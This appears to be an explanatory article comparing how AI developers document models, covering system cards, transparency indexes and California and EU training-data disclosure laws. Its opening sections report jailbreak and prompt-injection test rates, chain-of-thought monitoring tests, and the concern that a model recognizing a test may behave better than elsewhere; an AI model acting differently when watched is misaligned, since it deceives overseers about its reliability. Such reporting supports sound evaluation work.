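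OpenAI also found that both models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. This did not reassure Mowshowitz, who expects such tests to become more misleading over time. A model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than elsewhere. OpenAI had made a related point six days after publishing the first Astra's card, when it added a note that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

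The GPT-6 Astra card reports remaining failures more exactly. In a test of cybersecurity jailbreaks, the model refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that its automated attackers wrote the prompts to defeat earlier models, which makes those models look worse than they would in ordinary use. The tests also left out the product's classifiers, so the 8.5% failure rate is for the model alone.

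The other measurement concerns prompt injection, in which attackers hide instructions in outside material. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in tests, up from 96.23% before, so successful attacks fell from about 38 in 1,000 to about 2. That is a large improvement, but an attacker needs to succeed only once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 1,000 times would still have about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

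OpenAI used its automated attacker, GPT-Red, both to train Astra and to test it against prompt injection, so the model may do worse against unfamiliar methods. OpenAI also had an outside company, Gray Swan, run tests. OpenAI was franker about a similar problem in the GPT-5.4 card. The card acknowledges that both sets of injection tests came from data used in training, and that the scores don't show how well the model copes with new attacks. This warning about contamination appears next to the results.

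Comparing scores from different cards can mislead readers. HealthBench tests models on 5,000 realistic health conversations. In July 2026, OpenAI reported practically level scores on it for two models, with GPT-5.6 Sol at 55.6% before an adjustment for the length of its answers and GPT-5.4 at 55.7%. In March, however, OpenAI had reported 62.6% for GPT-5.4. A reader who compared that earlier score with GPT-5.6 Sol's would wrongly infer a fall of seven points.

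OpenAI warns in its cards that figures for older models come from later versions and "may vary slightly" from those at launch, but seven points is more than a slight difference. GPT-5.4's average answer on the test also became about a third shorter, falling from 3,311 characters to 2,275, so either the model or the way OpenAI ran the test must have changed. A researcher who quotes a score therefore needs to record which card it came from. Figures within a single card can also change. OpenAI corrected Astra's own HealthBench figures 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test.

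OpenAI has also dropped some tests from its cards. GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-5 on two tests of how well a monitor could spot problems in the model's chain of thought. After looking at individual cases, OpenAI concluded that faults in the grading probably caused much of the decline, and it decided to leave both tests out of future cards until it had fixed them. That is a reasonable way to treat a faulty test, but in the meantime readers can't see whether any real decline has continued.

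### Google and xAI

Google and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, have both released important models before documenting them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities and limitations. But in April 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, which a spokesperson called "forthcoming". In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, as Nolan (2025) reported in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*. xAI must have written one later, because its *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reuses a test from "the Grok 4 model card".

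Google used to describe its data in each card. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* lists web documents, code, images, audio, video and a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems. Anyone judging the model's mathematics scores would want to know whether that collection overlaps with the tests. Google also says it applied "safety filtering" in line with its commitment to developing AI safely, but that description doesn't specify what the filter removes.

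In the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025), Google said it was including more information than before and hoped that details about the training data would help developers. But the *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to the Gemini 3 Pro card for architecture, training data and data processing instead of describing them again. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) similarly referred readers to the Gemini 3.5 Flash card for a robotics model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, and added that it had also used data on robotics-related reasoning.

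Google's references have one advantage over OpenAI's repeated sentence, which is that they show that one model is based on another. A researcher who finds the same odd gap in both models therefore has a likely explanation. OpenAI's wording for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 doesn't show how much data the two models share.

xAI names a specific source. In its July 2026 card for Grok 4.5, xAI reports extra training on anonymized records of people's work in Cursor, a program for writing code. According to its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5 Update for Grok 4.6*, Grok 4.6 is a further-trained version of Grok 4.5 and also learned from Cursor data. On filtering, xAI is as vague as its competitors. It describes the data as "curated and filtered for quality and safety", and OpenAI uses exactly those words about Astra's text in its own European summary.

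| | OpenAI: GPT-6 Astra | Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | xAI: Grok 4.5 and 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | "diverse datasets"; data types and size bands in the European summary | Refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card | Cursor data named; other sources and size bands in the European summaries |
| Filtering | Reduces personal information; no amounts | Refers to the Gemini 3 Pro card | "quality and safety"; no definition of either |
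| Limitations | Measured failures and declines, some in the opening overview | Google counts known limitations among the essential contents of its model cards | xAI's stated aim is to report strengths and limitations "in quantitative and objective terms" |

xAI trained Grok 4.20 to decline requests that show a clear intent to break the law, but not to over-refuse "sensitive or controversial queries". OpenAI used "sensitive" for material it wanted to keep out of its training data, while xAI uses it for questions its model should generally answer. The policies don't strictly conflict, because they apply to different stages of development, but neither company defines the word in these passages. xAI's reliance on the law also requires judgement, since the same act can be legal in one country and a crime in another.

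Their test results are also hard to compare. For its *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), xAI tested the model with the system prompt it uses in production and also evaluated a new filter on incoming requests. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests on GPT-5.6 and Astra without system-level safeguards. If Grok refused more harmful requests than GPT-5.6, the difference might come from the system prompt.

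### A collection of 28 cards

Free Systems' website *Model Cards* turns developers' documents into trading cards so that visitors can compare models and look for gaps in what companies report. It covers 28 models from April 2025 to September 2026, including nine from OpenAI, seven from Anthropic, three from Meta, two from Google and one from xAI. These numbers depend partly on which models Free Systems included, so they don't show how much each company publishes. The site also gives Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 separate cards, although Anthropic documented both in a single system card.

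The GPT-6 Astra card is 28,000 words long, according to the site, and the 23 words on training data make up less than 0.1% of it. OpenAI devotes about 28 pages to whether people and programs can monitor the model's reasoning. Like Anthropic's cards, the document covers the model's behavior at length but gives researchers almost no information about its training data.

The collection includes Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro card but not its Gemini 3 Pro card, the only place Google described the training data for either model.

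## Thirteen companies scored: the Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have scored AI companies on disclosure three times since 2023. Their Foundation Model Transparency Index gives each company up to 100 points for what it discloses about its flagship foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies and reported an average of about 41, down from 58 the year before. IBM got 95, the highest score in any edition. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14 each.

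The December 2025 edition seems to be the latest a year later. It covers models such as Claude 4, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra have no scores yet.

### How the scoring works

The index has 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators, each worth one point. Thirty-four concern what went into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Thirty concern the model itself, including its abilities, its risks and the measures against them. The remaining 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company enforces its rules.

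In spring 2025 the team asked 23 companies to write reports answering all the questions, and seven did. That was 30%, down from 74% in 2024, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) from CRFM, the Stanford research centre that hosts the index. The team wrote reports on six more companies from public information because it considered them too important to leave out. The other ten got no score, so the average excludes them. They include Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, which declined to write reports.

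Two team members scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their provisional scores and could correct or add to their answers. This stage raised the average score by nearly 10 points, almost a quarter of the final average, mostly through the companies' replies. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points.

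Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others. They could include information they had never published, which the team could not have found. They may also have been more open to begin with.

### One question, three answers

The scoring can be strict. Indicator 13, for example, covers the methods a developer uses to turn acquired data into training data. A company gets the point only if it discloses every method that substantively changes the content.

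OpenAI answered by quoting its o3 system card, which mentions "rigorous filtering to maintain data quality and mitigate potential risks". Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives this answer a 0 for lack of substance.

Anthropic's card for Claude 4 names two methods, deduplication and classification, but this disclosure also scored 0. The card introduces them with "including", so readers can't tell whether the list is complete. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* adds that "cleaning" and "filtering" could cover many different steps. Anthropic named the same two methods in its 2026 cards, so it would probably score 0 again.

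IBM earned the point with eight steps, which Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* gives in full:

1. remove computer code that lacks a permissive licence
2. remove everything from a blocklist of websites known for pirated or harmful content
3. extract the text from web pages and PDFs
4. keep 12 languages
5. remove duplicate documents
6. remove malware and hateful, abusive or profane text
7. remove low-quality documents
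8. score and filter the examples that teach the model to follow instructions

Two more indicators cover the purpose of each step and how the company carries it out. IBM got both points, and OpenAI and Anthropic got neither. Some of IBM's rules are exact, such as counting a document as low quality if its ratio of symbols to words is above 10%. But IBM doesn't give a threshold for the classifier that detects hateful text, or say how much text the classifier removed. So although IBM got full marks for data processing, readers can't tell from its answers whether a history of lynching or a collection of rap lyrics would have stayed in the data.

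### What the companies disclosed

The table gives each company's total score and the share of points it earned in three areas. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the models and who wrote each report.

| Company | Model | Report written by | Total | Data acquisition | Risks | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Company | 95 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
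| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Company | 72 | 58% | 40% | 40% |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | Company | 66 | 92% | 60% | 60% |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Index team | 46 | 25% | 60% | 80% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Company | 41 | 33% | 20% | 40% |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Company | 39 | 17% | 40% | 60% |
| OpenAI | o3 | Company | 35 | 8% | 60% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 32 | 17% | 20% | 20% |
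| Meta | Llama 4 | Company | 31 | 33% | 20% | 0% |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | 26 | 17% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | 18 | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Index team | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Index team | 14 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

One passage of the paper lists Anthropic at 43 and Meta at 28, but only the totals in the table match the published average. IBM's high score raises that average. The median score is 35, which belongs to OpenAI.

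OpenAI and Anthropic scored much higher on risks and mitigations than on data, and their system cards also cover risks more fully than data. OpenAI earned its only point for data acquisition by naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can block it. Only IBM named the sources of the data it licenses, although there have been many news reports about such deals at other companies.

Companies disclosed even less about what the data contain. Eight of the 13 got no points for the size of their data, its languages, its subjects, outside access to it or whether others could recreate it. Five disclosed the size, more than disclosed any of the other facts.

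None of the thirteen companies got the point for contamination. Twelve published results of ability tests, but none reported how much of each test was already in the training data. Even IBM hadn't measured this for its Granite 3 models, though it promised to do so for Granite 4.

Nine companies listed the risks they had considered, but only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested for them before release and published the results at release. Eight companies listed the mitigations they apply during post-training, and five of those explained which risk each one addresses. No company released enough for outsiders to repeat its tests of those mitigations. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability tests because good results help sales, whereas disclosing risks could help someone sue them.

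The top scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to other businesses, which may also explain their high scores. A bank that builds a product on another company's model takes on some of the model's risks and may demand to know where the training data came from, while few users of a chatbot app would ask.

Releasing a model's weights, so that anyone can download and run it, did not guarantee a high score. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which released theirs, averaged about 30, while Writer scored 72 with its weights kept private.

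### How much of the fall is real

Most of the drop in the average score, from 58 to 41 within a year and a half, came from a change in which companies the index covered rather than from companies becoming more secretive. The nine companies in both editions fell by only five or six points on average, to 49. The five companies that appeared only in the 2024 edition had averaged more than those nine, while the four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, averaged 21.5.

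The indicators also changed between 2024 and 2025. Nine of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging older ones. Some became stricter. In 2024, a company could earn a point with any clear description of several abilities, even one as broad as "text generation", but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it specifically trained for in post-training. Other changes made points easier to get. For several kinds of data, companies now need to name only their five largest sources, and they can earn some points by explaining that another company has the information.

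With so many changes, small differences in score mean little. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5 and Google 6, and the new questions alone could explain those drops. Anthropic had also written its own report in 2024 but not in 2025.

Mistral's fall from 55 to 18 is too large to explain in this way, but part of it reflects a change of product. The 2024 score was for Mistral 7B, whose weights anyone could download, and the 2025 score was for a closed model, about which Mistral disclosed much less.

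The clearest evidence that companies are disclosing less comes from questions that hardly changed between editions. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the company's report for the previous edition, shows that the rule for data size was already almost the same. Companies had to give a figure for each type of data, to at least one significant digit. AI21 Labs met that rule in 2024 with 1.2 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) but gave no figure for its newer model, so a stricter rule can't be the reason it lost the point. It still had the third-highest total in 2025, even though it disclosed less on this question. IBM gave a figure both times, 2.5 trillion tokens and then 12 trillion.

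OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. Meta, which wrote its own report in both years, had a broader decline, and its score fell from 60 to 31. Its technical report for Llama 2 listed the kinds of requests the model should not help with, such as those about terrorism or eating disorders. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and the team found no similar list elsewhere.

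Some large companies did become less open, then, but the headline figure of 17 points greatly exaggerates the change.

### What a point is worth

Each indicator counts equally, so a company gets as much credit for reporting how much water it used in training as it would for measuring contamination. Only the contamination measurement helps a researcher who needs to know whether a test score is trustworthy.

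A company can also earn a point by explaining why it has nothing to report. Wan and colleagues name IBM as one of three companies that disclosed evaluations of how well their mitigations work, but IBM said that it does not measure risk before applying its mitigations, because a model at that stage can't yet follow instructions and the usual tests don't suit it. The team accepted this explanation and gave IBM the point. The same answer scored 0 on the next indicator, which covers whether outsiders could repeat the evaluation.

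A company may earn a point while disclosing little, as two answers about data sources show. OpenAI gave much the same sentence as in its GPT-5 card and got a 0 because the exact methods were unclear. Anthropic got the point for mentioning public information, its crawler, third parties, paid contractors, users who had agreed to the use of their data, and data it generated itself. Anthropic's answer is better, but neither company indicated which subjects its data cover.

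Wan and colleagues tightened some indicators because earlier editions had given points for useless disclosures. But on a yes-or-no question, a barely sufficient answer always gets the same score as an excellent one.

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin rates usefulness separately from transparency. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) assesses the summary of training data that Anthropic published for that model to comply with European law. The summary scored 56% for transparency and 49% for usefulness. The gap was much wider for crawled web pages, at 65% and 24%, because Anthropic described its crawlers adequately but not the content they had collected. Website owners can use a crawler's name to block it, but the name doesn't help someone who wants to know what the model learned.

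Usefulness is also hard to score. The lab gave Anthropic's section on private data 100% for usefulness but only 35% for transparency. Usefulness has two parts, accessibility and comprehension, and the lab rated only comprehension here, so a section can evidently score well because it says little and is therefore easy to understand.

The Stanford centre behind the index has partnerships with IBM and Google. Wan and colleagues disclose this and say that it did not affect the scores. They also published every answer with the reason for its score, so readers can check whether they favoured IBM.

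### Why the AI Transparency Atlas gives higher scores

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, December 2025) automatically scored the documents of 50 models and reached very different results for some of the same companies. xAI and Anthropic each got about 80%, compared with 14 and 46 points in the Stanford index.

Mamirov and colleagues first examined the documentation for five leading models and 100 model cards from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They found 947 different section titles, including 97 for information on how to use a model. This inconsistency makes it hard to find and compare the same fact in two cards. Architecture, test metrics and computing needs appeared in more than 90% of the Hugging Face cards, and safety evaluation in about 65%, often with little detail.

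They then built a scoring program that searches the web for a model's documents on each topic and passes what it finds to three language models. Each one labels the information as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. The program takes the majority label for each topic and adds up the results using fixed weights.

Those weights explain much of the difference. Safety evaluation and critical risks, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, make up 45% of the Atlas score. Training data makes up 15%, and hardware, software and energy use another 5%. A company that disclosed nothing in these last two areas but documented everything else would still get 80%. On the Stanford index, a company that disclosed nothing about what went into its model could get at most 66 points, and to reach that it would have to answer difficult questions about who uses the model and for what. The Atlas gives some credit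 for basic facts such as the model's version and release date, but it has no category for contamination.

The two projects also looked at different models. The Stanford team scored xAI's Grok 3, while Mamirov and colleagues reviewed Grok 4.1, for which xAI had published a model card with a lot of material on refusals and attacks. Some of xAI's higher score may therefore reflect better documentation.

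The automatic scoring may also be too generous. Wan and colleagues tried their own AI agent on the six companies that hadn't written reports. On average across these companies, it found information the human team had missed for 13 of the 100 indicators, and missed information the team had found for eight. It also returned passages that looked relevant but weren't, and it often took an expert to tell. Having three language models vote will correct a mistake that only one of them makes, but all three could make the same mistake.

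The Atlas is faster and cheaper to produce than the Stanford index, which took its team a year. Scoring all 50 models cost less than $3. When companies release new models every few months, a rough score for the current model may be more useful than a careful score for one already replaced. The Atlas can also show where documents are weakest. Information about deception is worth 4 points per model, and the 50 models together lost 148 of the 200 available points.

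But a company can score 80% on the Atlas by writing a good deal about safety, without explaining how it made the model. The Stanford results are a better source for researchers who need to know about training data.

### What outsiders can check: Granite, OLMo and Apertus

IBM's answers about its Granite models show how much a company can disclose about its training data. About 80% of the documents other than code are in English, 2.3% in French and only 0.19% in Arabic. By subject, 40% of the documents concern finance and business and 6% health. If Granite handles Arabic poorly, or uses financial language when writing about other subjects, these proportions are a likely explanation. However, IBM calculated them before it chose how much of each source to use, so the proportions the model learned from may differ.

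Outsiders can also check figures this detailed against one another. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six calculations per token for each of the model's weights, or parameters. Granite 3.0 8B has 8 billion parameters, and IBM trained it on 12 trillion tokens, which gives about 5.8 × 10²³ calculations. IBM reports 5.66 × 10²³, so the three figures are consistent.

Another set of figures is less consistent. IBM says it trained the model on 768 chips over 120 days, for a total of 832,102 chip-hours. If all the chips had run day and night, the total would have been about 2.2 million. Perhaps IBM ran them for only part of that period, or used fewer chips for some of the time, but it doesn't explain the difference. IBM still got full marks because the index scores disclosure and not consistency, though outsiders could notice the discrepancy only because IBM disclosed the numbers.

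IBM names the datasets used to train Granite and links to the public ones, but it has not released some of its own, and licences prevent it from sharing others. Outsiders can most closely examine the web data, a dataset of 10 trillion tokens called GneissWeb, which IBM made by filtering Common Crawl, an enormous public collection of web pages. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* explains that IBM gave the recipe and the filtering software to the Linux Foundation, which supports open software, and that Common Crawl has published GneissWeb's annotations. A researcher can therefore repeat the filtering and see what it removes, which is impossible with Claude or GPT-6.

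Readers still need to check which version an answer describes. The index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it scored, but IBM's training and risk figures are for Granite 3.0, and some of IBM's other answers describe Granite 4. IBM has begun to publish an "AI bill of materials", a structured list of what went into a model. According to IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI*, such a list covers models, datasets, code, hardware, data processing and governance. If IBM makes one for each version, such confusion should become rarer.

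OLMo and Apertus are more open than Granite, but neither has a score because the index covers only companies. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases OLMo's training data along with its weights, code and copies of the model saved during training. Two Swiss universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They released the weights, saved copies, training code and the scripts that prepare the data, so that others can reconstruct the training data from public sources. If a website's owner had opted out of AI crawling, they also removed its pages from the training data, including pages collected before the opt-out.

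OLMo lets researchers answer questions that no system card from OpenAI or Anthropic settles. If the model answers an exam question perfectly, researchers can search the training data for that question to see whether the model could have memorized it. If the model lacks knowledge of a certain explosive, a similar search shows whether the data contain any pages about it. If there are many, something else must explain the gap, perhaps post-training, and researchers can test an earlier copy of the model to find out.

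## Laws that require training-data summaries in California and the European Union

Two laws now require AI developers to publish at least a summary of their training data. Few would voluntarily release the data itself, as OLMo's makers do. California's AB 2013 took effect on January 1, 2026. The European Union's AI Act has required a public summary for new general-purpose models since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce that rule a year later. The summaries have added some facts that system cards lack, but most of the summaries are vague, and they reveal very little about filtering.

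### California's twelve categories

Section 3111 of the California Civil Code requires developers to post documentation about their training data on their websites before they offer Californians a generative AI system or a substantial update to one. The rule covers both free and paid systems released since January 1, 2022. It exempts systems used only for security, aircraft operation, or national defence.

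The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets that covers at least twelve subjects. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* deals with them in five short paragraphs. Anthropic published a longer statement with numbered entries. The law firm Goodwin describes parts of it in *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), and Tyler Johnston quotes others in *Why is Anthropic's training data disclosure AI-generated?*

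| What the summary must cover | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, trainers and researchers; no names | Public internet data, third parties, users and human evaluators; no names |
| 2. How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it "better understand human language and the world" | Explained in an entry of its own |
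| 3. Number of data points, which may be a range | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| 4. Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Text, images, human preferences, and safety and adversarial data |
| 5. Whether any data are under copyright, trademark or patent | Some "may be protected by copyright"; some are in the public domain | Some may be subject to other people's rights; some are in the public domain |
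| 6. Whether the developer bought or licensed datasets | Access through partners; no mention of purchases or licences | Some data come through "commercial arrangements" |
| 7. Whether they include personal information | They may | Present "incidentally" in data from the internet |
| 8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information | They may | They may, if web pages or acquired datasets contain it |
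| 9. Any cleaning, processing or other modification, and its purpose | "a variety of techniques" to improve performance and accuracy; steps to reduce personal information | Tools that obscure sensitive data where appropriate |
| 10. When the developer collected the data, and whether it still does | Since about 2018, and continuing | Varies by model; refers readers to the model's card |
| 11. When the developer first used the datasets | 2021 | No dates |
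| 12. Whether it used synthetic data | Yes | Yes |

(Aggregate consumer information means facts about groups of consumers, with individual identities removed.)

Item 9 is the one that concerns filtering. The law doesn't use that word, but removing pages from a dataset surely counts as modifying it. Developers must disclose whether they modified their datasets and why, but not what they removed. OpenAI's answer could describe a company that only deletes duplicate pages or one that deletes every page about explosives. It doesn't mention removing harmful content, which OpenAI described, though vaguely, in its system cards up to GPT-5.6.

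Developers tend to answer item 2 with advertising. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) says the datasets further the company's mission to create models that unite "emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". OpenAI likewise mentions human creativity and medical research, but neither answer would help a hospital decide whether a model has learned enough about medicine.

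OpenAI also published a single statement for all its systems and named no individual model in it, so readers can't use it to help explain why two of the models behave differently.

Johnston argues that Anthropic's statement falls short of the law on several items. He estimates that "billions of tokens" is too low by a factor of at least 10,000, since Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion in 2024. Technically, 15 trillion is 15,000 billion, but few people would read "billions" that way. For item 10, Anthropic refers readers to its cards, but Johnston found no collection dates in the card for Claude Opus 4.7, and the training sections of the Fable cards don't give them either.

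Johnston also suspects that Claude wrote the statement, because an AI detector classed the text as entirely AI-generated and the file's title still began with "[DRAFT]". Claude's authorship would matter mainly if nobody at Anthropic had checked the answers against the company's actual data, and outsiders can't tell whether anyone did. Johnston still thinks the statement may be the best among its peers, because OpenAI's and xAI's are shorter and just as vague.

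His complaint about the law itself is more useful to researchers. Developers have to disclose when they first used a dataset, which few people need to know, but not whether the data contain benchmark questions or information about biological weapons, or how they filtered such material. A company could therefore comply with all twelve items without making its test scores any easier to interpret.

AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own. A state legislative committee's analysis identified California's Unfair Competition Law as a likely way to enforce it, and the state's Justice Department has requested money for the work (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The courts now have a part in deciding how much detail the state can demand.

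### xAI's challenge in court

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have stopped the state from enforcing the law against it during the case.

xAI argues, among other things, that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and a trade secret is a kind of property that loses its value once competitors know it. Developers spend a lot of money finding out which data to use and how to clean them, and Goodwin compares the result to a secret recipe. xAI told the appeal court that even a partial account of its sources could alert rivals to data worth collecting.

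xAI's other main argument is that the law compels speech, which the First Amendment limits the government's power to do. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that the law serves a compelling interest and is closely fitted to it. Laws rarely survive that test. California replies that the summaries are factual product information that people can use to choose between models. Bonta called this "classic commercial speech" in his filing, as MLex reported in *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). Courts apply a less demanding test to commercial speech. xAI also objects that the law is too vague for developers to know what it requires.

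Judge Jesus Bernal denied the injunction on March 4, 2026. According to AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta*, he accepted that xAI could bring the case, since the law might harm it and the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against it. But he found that xAI was unlikely to win on any of its constitutional claims. In his view, xAI had made only general allegations about trade secrets and had not shown that it had unique datasets, or particular dataset sizes or methods, that disclosure would make worthless. If the state later took its property, xAI could sue for compensation. Bernal treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which roughly requires a law to advance a substantial public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. He concluded that AB 2013 would probably pass this test.

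Bernal ruled on a limited record, so his decision doesn't settle whether the law is constitutional. xAI might do better with evidence about a specific dataset, which courts can often examine in private. But it has since weakened its position a little by publishing a summary for Europe that names images from the social network X and records from Cursor among its training data. Those may not be the disclosures xAI fears most, but they show that it can name some sources and stay in business.

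In defending AB 2013, California's lawyers stress that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. If the courts uphold the law for that reason, the state will find it harder to argue later that a line such as OpenAI's "variety of techniques" isn't detailed enough. But if the state claims a right to more detail, xAI's fears become more plausible. Judge Danielle Forrest of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeal court that heard the case on November 18, asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end.

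The Ninth Circuit had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI. The court is considering only whether xAI should get temporary relief, and Bernal has paused the rest of the case until it rules. Developers still have to publish their summaries in the meantime.

### SB 53 and safeguards

The appeal could also affect California's SB 53, which covers safeguards against catastrophic risks rather than training data. Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce such risks, and to follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and outside evaluators' role. They can do this in a system card, so some of what companies used to include voluntarily is now required.

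SB 53 covers catastrophes, such as serious help with biological weapons, and lets companies redact trade secrets. It doesn't require them to report how often filters block harmless questions. In Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, supporters of AB 2013 who filed a brief in the xAI case warn that an xAI victory would provide a "roadmap" for attacking SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois.

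### The European template

European law gives companies less freedom than California's over the form of their summaries. Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content, using a template from the Commission's AI Office. The rule also applies to models whose weights anyone can download. Providers have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025.

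The Commission explains the template in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). It has three parts:

- general information, including the kinds of data and the size of each, chosen from three broad bands
- data sources: public datasets, private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and anything else
- data processing, mainly how the provider respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content

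The summary must cover every stage of training, including post-training. Providers don't have to disclose the mix of sources or list individual works, and they have to name private datasets from third parties only if these are publicly known. The European Commission chose these limits to protect trade secrets. The section on data processing leaves out most of what a training-data filter does, because providers don't have to report removing legal content there. For example, a provider could remove pornography involving adults, violent fiction and frank discussions of suicide, which are mostly legal, without mentioning it in that section.

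The size bands were too broad for comparing models. Maynard's *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record* compared 11 published summaries in July 2026. Six models were in the top band for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, and five were in the middle band, 1 billion to 10 trillion. The top band included both GPT-5.5 and SmolLM3, an open model with only 3 billion parameters. The questions about data sources separated the models better. Meta, OpenAI and xAI had used all six kinds of source that Maynard compared, whereas Apertus had used only public datasets. But Google had answered only three of those questions for Gemini 3 Pro, and its missing answers can't be read as "no".

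Companies were slow to publish summaries before the Commission could enforce the rule. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by January 12, 2026, and found five, none from a major provider. By July, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had each published at least one, probably in part because enforcement was approaching.

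Since August 2, 2026, the AI Office has been able to request documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order corrections, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The AI Office can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a particular book or photograph was in the training data.

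### The summary for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) shows that the template can elicit more disclosure. The seven-page document contains several facts that are missing from both the California statement and the Astra system card, which has 23 words on training data. OpenAI dated the summary September 2, the day before it put the model on the European market.

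OpenAI collected some of the data as late as August 6, 2026, less than a month before the release. It generated synthetic data with GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and models from other companies. It paid professionals to produce examples of office work. The data may also include conversations in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding product, depending on users' settings. To remove illegal content, OpenAI may use keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching, which compares files with digital fingerprints of known illegal ones.

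The synthetic data could matter to a researcher who compares the models' answers. If GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 give the same strange answer, Astra may have learned it from text that GPT-5.6 generated, so the researcher would be wrong to treat their agreement as independent confirmation.

The section on crawling is much weaker. In a footnote to its notice, the European Commission specifies a list of domain names, such as "example.com", covering the top 10% by amount of content. OpenAI names no domains and lists only kinds of sites, such as patent repositories, legal resources and "region-specific portals". It may be relying on the main text of the notice, which describes the list as a summary in "narrative form". A newspaper can't tell from OpenAI's document whether its site was among the most heavily crawled. The only public dataset that OpenAI names is Common Crawl, which IBM also used.

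OpenAI gives the period of crawling as about March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in 2015 and told Californians that it began collecting data in about 2018. The document does not explain the 2013 date. Perhaps somebody else crawled the oldest pages, or those pages first appeared in 2013.

### A form for regulators and business customers

Much of what researchers would like to know goes into a separate document, the *Model Documentation Form*, which the public doesn't see. The form is part of the transparency chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that providers can sign to show how they comply with the Act. OpenAI has signed the code, but xAI has signed only its chapter on safety and security.

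Each item on the form is marked for one or more of three recipients: the AI Office, national authorities, and downstream providers (firms that build products on someone else's model).

| Item on the form | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the provider cleaned and filtered the data, in about 300 words | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How it detects unsuitable sources, such as illegal content | Yes | Yes | No |
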